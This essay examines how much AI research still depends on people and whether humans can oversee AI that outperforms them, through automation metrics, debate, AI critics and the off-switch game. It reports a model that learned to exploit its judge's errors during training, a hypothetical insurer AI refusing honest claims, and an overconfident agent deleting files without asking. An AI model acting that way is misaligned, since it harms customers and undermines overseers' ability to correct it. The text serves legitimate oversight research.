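The direction of this bias is unclear. Newer models perform better alone, and in the 2024 review, a stronger AI was associated with a larger shortfall for the team. If that relationship holds, the published averages understate the shortfall for today's teams. But a newer model may also be better at explaining its reasoning, indicating uncertainty and requesting missing facts from the doctor, all of which could help the doctor contribute. Repeating the 70-doctor trial with a current model and unedited patient records would test this directly.

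## Are people still needed in AI research and software work?

People are still needed for now. In projects that last days or months, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves) can write the code and run the experiments, but people still choose the problems and judge the results. AI companies have measured the need for people most closely in their own research. An AI that could do that research alone could also build better successors without human help.

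Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that if agents replaced everyone who does AI research, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. If she is right, AI research is still below adequacy, the point at which machines can barely keep a sector going on their own. Her answer to her own removal test is a guess, because no AI company has tried working without its researchers. She isn't certain of it either, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

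Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years. She thinks parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, could follow a couple of years later. Supremacy, where output would rise if the people left, could come a year after that. Counting from 2026, the dates are roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects the last step to be short because AI companies at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, massively speeding up progress.

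Cotra expects AI production to come later. AI production covers making and running everything AI depends on, including chips, factories and power plants, so it requires robots and a wide range of physical skills. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra called it plausible that within five to ten years, or by about 2031 to 2036, an AI population could survive and grow without people. Such a population would need at least adequacy in AI production.

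### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

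By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that runs for eight hours counts as one agent-workday, however much it gets done. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and used an AI classifier to judge which ones the agents completed successfully. Between January and July, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks.

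This doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. Suppose agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, including 33 in which someone stepped in. Alone, the agents would have succeeded at only 27 if every intervention was necessary, and at all 60 if none was. Removing people during the tasks could therefore eliminate anywhere from none to 55% of the successes. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to repeat the tasks without letting anyone step in.

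People had also chosen the tasks. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, because an important decision, such as abandoning a project, can take fewer words than the code for one experiment.

OpenAI's people seem to be less necessary than before in one role, helping researchers fix problems with their experiments. Several teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, apparently because researchers now ask agents instead.

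Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

- At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
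- At AL5, it finds a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so the figures would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

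Even if Claude led all of the work, Anthropic's research might still be below adequacy, because it would still need people to write the high-level prompts. The index also doesn't measure how carefully people supervise. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, one of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Researchers may also check the agents they use themselves.

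None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased output about fourfold. But in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI.

AI could make coding much faster without speeding up the whole project as much. Suppose coding takes up half of a 100-day project, and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 62.5 days, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only halve the time. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from those that do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the slow part at Anthropic is now human code review.

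### Agents with a research question and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing people from a project. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that weren't yet public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when data given to a model for analysing tables has shifted away from what it was built to handle.

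Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a further budget for computing. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

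The agents also had sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches. But they abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, criticised the agent for concluding, after a few signals failed, that no useful signal existed.

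The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seem to have lacked the judgment to recognise which flaws were fatal and start again. We can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved to be rejected and it might have rejected a good one too.

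The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two questions are also a small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of them. A bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on such open-ended research. Agents do much better when they can keep trying to improve their score on a fixed measure, and Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is of that kind.

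The experiment also had no human-AI team, so it doesn't show how much a person would have added. An hour of advice from the authors on the second day might have rescued both papers or made no difference. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who ran agents on large software engineering (SWE) projects expects 15 minutes of tips every day or so to help a lot, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. However, the agents weren't very good at using advice. If the tips do work, an hour of a person's time could become more valuable even as projects require fewer hours of it.

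### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In April 2026, merged pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

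A study by He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and doubled after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so most companies would probably gain less.

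This is evidence of augmentation only, since the study didn't test agents working alone. It does show how human supervision changed. Each reviewer's load doubled, and within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

Developers didn't have to undo or fix a larger share of changes after merging them. Perhaps human review had been catching few errors, or the automated reviewers were catching the errors that people used to catch. Some errors may also take longer to surface than the study lasted.

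*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) looks for the same change in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and this rate hardly changed after coding agents came into use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

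The human review rate was much lower for "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, and fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, which was already lower than the rate for other contributors. Heavy use of agents can explain only part of the difference.

### What people still supplied

In all these cases, people chose the problem. The agents given six days had excellent research questions because researchers had already spent months on them. People also decided what counted as a result, as when the authors rejected conclusions the agents had been willing to submit.

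People also contributed context that nobody had written down. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite one of the organisation's articles from the underlying data, with earlier articles as a guide to style. Claude left out the graphs and some of the survey questions, and gave unsupported explanations. About forty comments over two rounds fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and the writer would rather have started again. The writer blamed Claude's poor data analysis and graphing, and its lack of context about how they like to write.

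Missing context may also explain why AI raised output at the software company mostly in newer code and hardly at all in old code. Developers who have worked on a system for ten years may know why it has certain oddities even if no document explains them. But the study didn't test this explanation, and old code could be harder for AI for other reasons.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes a model of why human effort doesn't disappear as agents improve. A task consists of *E* decisions. A fraction of them, *ν*, are novel, which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person must also check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces the agent can handle. If each of these costs a fixed amount of effort per decision, the total human effort *H* is:

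H = (ν + c_check + c_correct + c_divide) × E

Suppose a project has 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are novel and take a person a minute each to specify. Checking all 1,000 at three seconds each takes another 50 minutes, so the person spends 150 minutes, ignoring any other time the project requires. A better agent that needs help with only 10 decisions reduces this to 60 minutes. But a project twice as large would take the person twice as long with either agent. Under the model, better agents make human effort a smaller share of the work, but that effort still grows in proportion to the task until the agent needs no help at all. It then drops to a fixed amount, such as the time needed to write the initial request.

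Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions. Simulations in the paper produce the same pattern, but they generate tasks according to the model, so they aren't independent evidence for it. These are the assumptions and what would happen if each were false:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of each other | One general instruction could settle many smaller decisions, so effort might grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
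| Each decision is either novel or routine | The final drop in effort would be less sudden, but effort would still grow in proportion to the task |
| Checking takes longer when there is more output | Automatic tests could reduce checking to a fixed cost |
| The person knows what they want from the start | A person who works it out along the way has to stay involved, while an agent with its own goals needs no instructions |
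| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Effort could grow far more slowly than the task |

If the model fails, Liang thinks the most likely reason is that agents start learning during a task. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel falls as the agent learns, from certainty for the first decision to 1 in 10 for the tenth and 1 in 1,000 for the thousandth. The person would then have to specify an average of seven or eight decisions in a project of 1,000, and less than one more in a project of 2,000.

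To test the model, researchers could give the same agent projects of different sizes but similar novelty, require the same quality each time, and record how long people spend on each. If a project ten times as large took only twice as much human time, the model would be wrong for that kind of work.

In the model, human effort can be roughly fixed when work is both routine and easy to check, and the projects described by Redwood Research fit that case. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, agents did what seemed to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code quality was low. The agents could test that software easily and automatically. The research questions in the NeurIPS papers were neither routine nor easy to check.

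The model gives less reason to think that people will stay necessary. A decision stops being novel once an agent can predict it, and the model places no limit on how quickly that could happen. It also treats the right decision as whatever the person intended. This makes sense for the landlord who wants to keep his garage, because he is the authority on what he wants. But a researcher choosing between two experiments is predicting which will be more informative, and she could be wrong. If an AI could predict this better, it wouldn't need her answer, however novel the decision was.

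### Could AI take over these tasks next?

People who expect AI to take over the research work that humans still do can point to how quickly it has taken over other parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later.

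People could also stop being needed to choose the next step in research. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions with a person's choice. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. At 64%, a person could still help by spotting the cases where her own choice was better. Choosing the next step is also easier than deciding which problem is worth six months of work.

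The writer at Epoch AI expects people to move to new tasks as AI takes over their current ones. For example, if Claude became better than the staff at preparing questions for a podcast guest, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The writer thinks this could continue for a surprisingly long time, but that "the last bottlenecks will eventually fall."

Judgment may take longer to automate than coding. The researcher at Redwood Research thinks AI's judgment is often quite bad and is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to do long tasks, especially in fields where AI companies can't easily train it by trial and error. But they also think much AI progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast agents with mediocre judgment might speed up that progress a lot while people supply the ideas.

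CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research is. Some forecasters have recently moved their predictions earlier. One at the AI Futures Project now expects that by mid-2028 an AI company would prefer losing its software engineers to losing its AI, having previously expected this by late 2029. A researcher at Redwood puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. By that estimate, the work will probably still need people then.

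## Can people check work they could not do themselves?

People can often check work they couldn't have done, but only when they have something to check it against. So they may still be useful as supervisors after they stop being useful as partners. In software, for example, AI now writes much of the code, and people have far more of it to review.

### When checking is easier than doing

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, which even someone who might not have found the numbers can do. Formal proofs make the same kind of checking possible for larger problems. The author writes every step in a language that a small program can check against the rules of logic, so a reader only has to make sure that the proof proves the right statement.

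A program is also easy to check if its tests cover everything it has to do. To check that a program has sorted a list, we only need to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Most software doesn't have tests that complete, and passing incomplete tests shows only that the program works in the cases they cover.

Strategies are much harder to check. A reviewer can find an arithmetic mistake in a five-year business plan, but judging whether the plan will work takes much of the knowledge needed to write a good one. A diagnosis is also hard to check if nobody finds out what happened to the patient. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same divide in training AI models. The evidence for supervising a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and coding, where a step may have a verifiable answer, but open-ended work by AI agents often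 has no such answers.

Sometimes people can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgments of this kind to estimate how often an AI is right on tasks that no single expert could do. Suppose each question has ten possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the nine wrong ones, with each equally likely to be ruled out. If the AI gives the ruled-out answer to 2% of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 18%, because the experts catch only one in nine of its errors. This method estimates the AI's error rate but leaves most of the individual errors undetected.

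### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose the insurer's AI decides 100,000 claims and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catching 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejecting 1% of its correct decisions. She stops 80 of the 100 errors, but she also rejects 999 of the 99,900 correct decisions.

The review is worthwhile only if the 80 errors it stops would do more harm than its 999 false rejections, so an error has to be more than about 12.5 times as harmful as a false rejection. If an error means paying a fraudulent claim of $50,000 and a false rejection means $100 of extra paperwork, the review is clearly worthwhile. It probably isn't worthwhile if a false rejection means refusing to pay an honest customer.

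The same reviewer is far more useful if the AI gets 1 claim in 20 wrong:

| | AI errs once in 1,000 | AI errs once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100,000 claims | 100 | 5,000 |
| Errors she stops | 80 | 4,000 |
| Correct decisions she rejects | 999 | 950 |
| Share of her rejections that are right | 7% | 81% |
| Review pays if an error costs more than | 12.5 false rejections | 0.24 false rejections |

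In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct work, then review pays when:

cost of an error ÷ cost of a false rejection > *f*(1 − *e*) ÷ (*c* × *e*)

When errors are rare, making the AI ten times as reliable raises this threshold about tenfold. Her rejections also go from mostly right to mostly wrong, so she no longer meets the condition of human correction, even though her skill hasn't changed.

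These figures leave out her pay. At two minutes per claim, she spends about 3,300 hours on the whole batch. That is 50 minutes for each error she stops if the AI errs once in 20 claims, and almost 42 hours if it errs once in 1,000.

The insurer could reduce both costs by having her check only the claims on which the AI's confidence is lowest. If 10,000 such claims contained 90 of the 100 errors, she would stop 72 errors and reject 99 correct decisions. Review would then be worthwhile if an error cost the insurer more than 1.4 times as much as a false rejection. But this works only if the AI's confidence is low on the claims it is likely to get wrong.

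### Why reviewers get worse as machines get better

So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches 80% of errors, however rare they are. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives several reasons to expect her to catch a smaller share as the machine improves. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about people who monitor automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

One reason is that attention lapses. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person loses concentration within about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. The insurer's reviewer would see an error only about once every 33 hours. If she caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, an error would have to cost 25 times as much as a false rejection for her work to pay.

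Reading a claim takes more thought than watching a dial, so she might stay alert for longer. But having a task doesn't guarantee attention. Plants made operators write down readings, and Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

People also lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators adjust an industrial process smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only monitored the process for years may have become inexperienced again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, since later operators would never have that experience.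 Similarly, an examiner hired after the AI takes over may never have decided a claim herself.

The most serious problem is that even an alert, practised person may not be able to tell whether the machine is right. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. If the machine uses more information and more precise rules than she can, she can't check its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if her judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to approve them, which is why Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

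That is too pessimistic about work that is easier to check than to do. Bainbridge was considering decisions that a person has to check as they happen, and a reviewer with a week to examine a contract is in a better position. Bainbridge also suggests that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, and that the computer could work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. All of these remedies cost money or reduce output. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

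### Letting non-experts question the model

Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. These methods are hard to test on AI that surpasses every expert, because nobody could reliably grade the results. Researchers therefore often use sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, and researchers measure how well they did by asking experts or using answers that experts have already established.

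In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people asked a chatbot about difficult questions before answering them. People using the chatbot were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data for *Confirmation bias* (2025), they found that people did worse on factual questions when the conversation went beyond one exchange. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That could improve accuracy without anyone spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning, but it would stop working once the model could answer every question they could.

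Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 participants four questions each on subjects that most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four. Participants first answered unaided, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again.

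Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, and with the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 where it was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model's answer had changed to the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its responses, worked out the answer from information in them, or both. So some of them could check the model's answers, but overall they lost more by doubting its correct answers than they gained on its wrong ones.

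Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people checked a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Another approach is to ask people for guidance before the model does the work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system for people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. It divides the plan into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks from a set of options or says they don't know or don't care. The researchers scored each plan by the share of the user's requirements it met.

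With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score was 0.36 after an ordinary conversation and 0.55 after the structured questions. But ordinary conversation was a weak baseline, since a coding tool that used the same model and asked the user nothing scored 0.46. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, such a tool scored 0.60, and the structured questions raised that only to 0.62. An AI model played the user in most of the tests, and another graded the plans. Even if the method works as well with people, it helps users express what they want, like the landlord who asked to keep his garage. It doesn't show that they could find a mistake in the finished website or judge it better than an AI could.

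### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Proponents hope that a model can expose its opponent's errors even when the judge couldn't have found them.

Suppose one model reports the total of 1,024 entries in a ledger, and a second model disputes it. The judge doesn't have time to add up all the entries, so she asks the first model for the subtotal of each half. If the total is wrong but the two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the second model identifies which. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, each requiring one addition from the judge, only one entry is in dispute, and she can settle it by looking that entry up.

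*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theoretical result based on this intuition. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can correctly settle questions that would take far too long to work out directly, as long as the work doesn't require too much memory. But real debaters make mistakes, and many disagreements are hard to break into simple points. Two models arguing about a business strategy, for example, may never reach a point that the judge can look up. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together, rather than compete, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

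Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve (51% before and 49% after). Accuracy was highest, at 65%, in groups whose members voted after reading the debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more.

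The researchers also used AI models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 85% before reading the debates and 90% after, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 93% before and 96% after. Carro and colleagues emphasise that people gained from debate while most AI judges didn't gain significantly. But final accuracy matters more than the gain when choosing a judge, and people were far less accurate after the debates than these two models were before them.

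The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the experiment hardly tested whether they could judge claims about things they didn't know. When the researchers told them to start from an assigned belief, which was false half the time, most scored between 50% and 61% after the debates, about the same as the people. But that handicap is artificial, and the experiment gives no clear example of a person judging a debate better than an AI.

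AI companies might also use debate without a human judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weaker Gemini model judged a stronger one's answers to mathematics problems during training. Without debate, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but when a critic argued against its answers, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. The researchers could tell when the judge was wrong because the problems had known answers. Mistakes in judging strategies would be much harder to detect. The researchers also had to place limits on the debaters, because the critic might otherwise learn to exploit the judge.

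### Reviewing with an AI critic

An AI critic points out possible flaws in a piece of work, or gathers evidence about it, and a person then judges the work. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

AI reviewers now find real problems in scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals, and judged that 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But three AI reviewers together made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did, and they repeated each other far more than people did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey at the AI conference AAAI in which 47% of the people who ran the reviewing agreed that the AI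 review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The people in both studies were experts checking work that people like them could do, so the results may not carry over to work that no expert could do.

Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking a large number of outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. The AI searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with its final answer. People took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

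| Who checked the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People clearly improved on an AI judge that was more accurate overall, because the AI's confidence showed which sentences it judged less accurately. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people without its help were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

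How well people did depended heavily on what the AI showed them. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better where it was right (79% instead of 71%) and no worse where it was wrong. Seeing the AI argue for both answers, in a kind of one-round debate, made no measurable difference.

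The best arrangement took almost 100 hours to get about 70 more sentences right, because about five people rated each of the 280 sentences at roughly 15 ratings an hour. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as the raters became more practised, and by then, seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Practised raters working without assistance could still improve on the AI by deciding the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

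*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a much wider range of work. Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, also worked on this one. The 3,957 items included spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans by AI agents and biased judgments. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Claude wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which to follow would have scored 78.0%.

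None of the methods came close to that. The researchers tried many ways of using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best rule in hindsight for each combination of task and method, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. One likely reason is that the models' confidence was only a rough guide to when they were wrong.

AI help also made people less likely to correct the AI. When people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each, their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, about a point more than Gemini scored alone. Accuracy on items Gemini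 had got wrong still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with either kind of help also missed more of the unsafe plans.

The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, and the raters were online workers rather than specialists. They also selected tasks on which a model had scored below 70%, to leave room for people to help. Even so, the results show how a supervisor can become less useful even as her overall accuracy rises. If a company uses an AI's verdict whenever the AI is confident, her accuracy on the errors that remain matters more than her overall accuracy.

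### What happens as the gap grows

In all of these experiments, someone knew the right answers. With AI that surpasses every expert, people would have to rely on a method without being able to confirm that it still worked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study that tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Oversight succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger. The paper also cites earlier work which found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics.

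Better critics help a human supervisor only if she can tell which of their criticisms are right, and she may not be able to if she has to choose between persuasive explanations. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems may have to supply evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can check for themselves. The insurer's AI, for example, could point to two receipts with the same serial number instead of explaining at length why a claim looks suspicious. The reviewer could then check the receipts even if she would never have thought to compare them.

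## Is human oversight needed when it does not make the work more accurate?

Human oversight can be necessary even when the supervisor is less accurate than the AI, because the AI can be better than any person at a task and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the insurer trains its AI to keep the cost of claims down. The AI becomes better than any examiner at spotting fraud, but it also learns which honest customers are unlikely to appeal, and refuses their claims too. The examiner couldn't improve its judgments about fraud, but she could notice that it was refusing people the company owed money, and stop it. A more capable AI would still have this problem, and would be even better at finding customers who are unlikely to appeal.

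### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, the AI is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The AI wants to do what is good for her but doesn't know *U*. She has a better idea of it, although she couldn't have written out all her preferences in advance. The AI has three options:

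- act without giving her a chance to intervene, which produces *U*;
- tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the AI off;
- switch itself off, which produces 0.

A perfect supervisor allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Without her, the AI has to decide based on the average value, acting if that is positive and switching itself off otherwise. If E stands for the average over everything the AI considers possible, she adds:

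E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files. With probability 0.9, their owner doesn't need them and the deletion is worth $10 to her. With probability 0.1, she does need them and loses $50. Deleting them without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4 on average. If the agent asks her first and she always answers correctly, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = $9, because she prevents every loss. Her oversight adds $5 even if she knows nothing about managing files, since she only has to know which ones she wants to keep.

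If she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether or not the files matter, waiting for her yields an average of 9(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 9 − 14*e* dollars. This is more than the $4 average from acting without her as long as *e* is below about 0.36. A supervisor who is wrong 30% of the time is less accurate than an AI that always deletes the files, which is right 90% of the time. But waiting for her still raises the average result to $4.80, because she prevents most of the $50 losses.

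The value of waiting for her also depends on which mistakes she makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the probability that she allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means a more error-prone person. With *β* = 10, she blocks 27% of the useful deletions but allows fewer than 1% of the harmful ones. She is wrong 24% of the time overall, and waiting for her is worth about $6.50. With the same overall error rate, waiting would be worth $5.60 if she were equally likely to misjudge useful and harmful deletions. Real supervisors may instead err more when more is at stake, if the most harmful actions are also the hardest to recognise.

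Some people shouldn't have an off switch at all. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler has no idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the AI's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve:

value of waiting = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *μ* is the AI's average estimate of *U*, and *σ*² is the variance of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty. The person's responsiveness, *r*, is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, and *c* is the probability that she overrules what the AI would have done. If she pressed the switch at random, *r* would be zero and waiting could only lose value. An AI that is completely certain has a *σ*² of zero, so it gains nothing by waiting for anyone who might overrule it.

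### An AI that is too sure of itself

The AI bases this calculation on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it thinks that 1% of such deletions are harmful when the true figure is 30%, and that its supervisor is wrong 10% of the time.

| Choice | What the AI expects | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | $9.40 | −$8.00 |
| Wait for the supervisor | $8.86 | $4.80 |

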